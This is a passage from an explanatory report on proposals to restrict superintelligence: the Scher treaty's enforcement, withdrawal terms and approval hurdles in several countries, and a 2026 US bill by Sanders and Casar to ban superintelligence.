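Each country would enforce the rules at home and pass its own laws on penalties. The Council could demand extra monitoring, call for sanctions or make a country give up AI hardware. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence that a project was aimed at superintelligence could use cyberattacks or military force to stop it, even in a country that had never joined. Members would agree not to retaliate against a proportionate attack, and the Council would review the attack afterwards.

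The United States and China would have vetoes, which would make the agreement harder to enforce against them. A surprise inspection would need the Council's approval, so China could block one at a Chinese site. Scher and colleagues partly address this by letting American and Chinese intelligence agencies check compliance independently. If those agencies found a violation, though, the remaining options could be sanctions outside the Council or an attack on a nuclear power.

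A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice after extraordinary events. It would first have to hand over or disable its advanced chip-making equipment and any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It could still face attack if it later tried to build superintelligence. The United States would therefore have to dismantle most of its AI industry to regain the legal right to set its own rules. Like Kokotajlo's kill switches, these penalties would deter a country from leaving to race ahead, but they would also apply to a newly elected majority that withdrew in good faith.

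Approval would be difficult in most of the countries discussed here. Denmark would probably need at least the Article 20 procedure, because the technical body could order a pause in a training run. Norway would be very unlikely to treat the transfer as limited. Germany's court might object to letting two foreign governments rewrite the treaty without a vote in the German parliament. In the United States, a president who avoided the two-thirds vote would still need Congress to pass the penalties.

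Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for their treaty, and describe a gradual path towards it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and shared information, then test ways to verify limits before making the limits binding. Legislatures could vote on each stage using evidence from the previous one, instead of accepting the whole system at once.

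A country could also ban superintelligence by itself. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in September 2026, along with a pause on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Under their bill, people who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill was unlikely to pass Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

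According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill's definition includes systems that match human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Companies could reasonably ask whether that includes models they already sell. But Congress could fix the definition or repeal the ban without another country's consent. The law would not bind Chinese developers, however, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. The bill would therefore also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.
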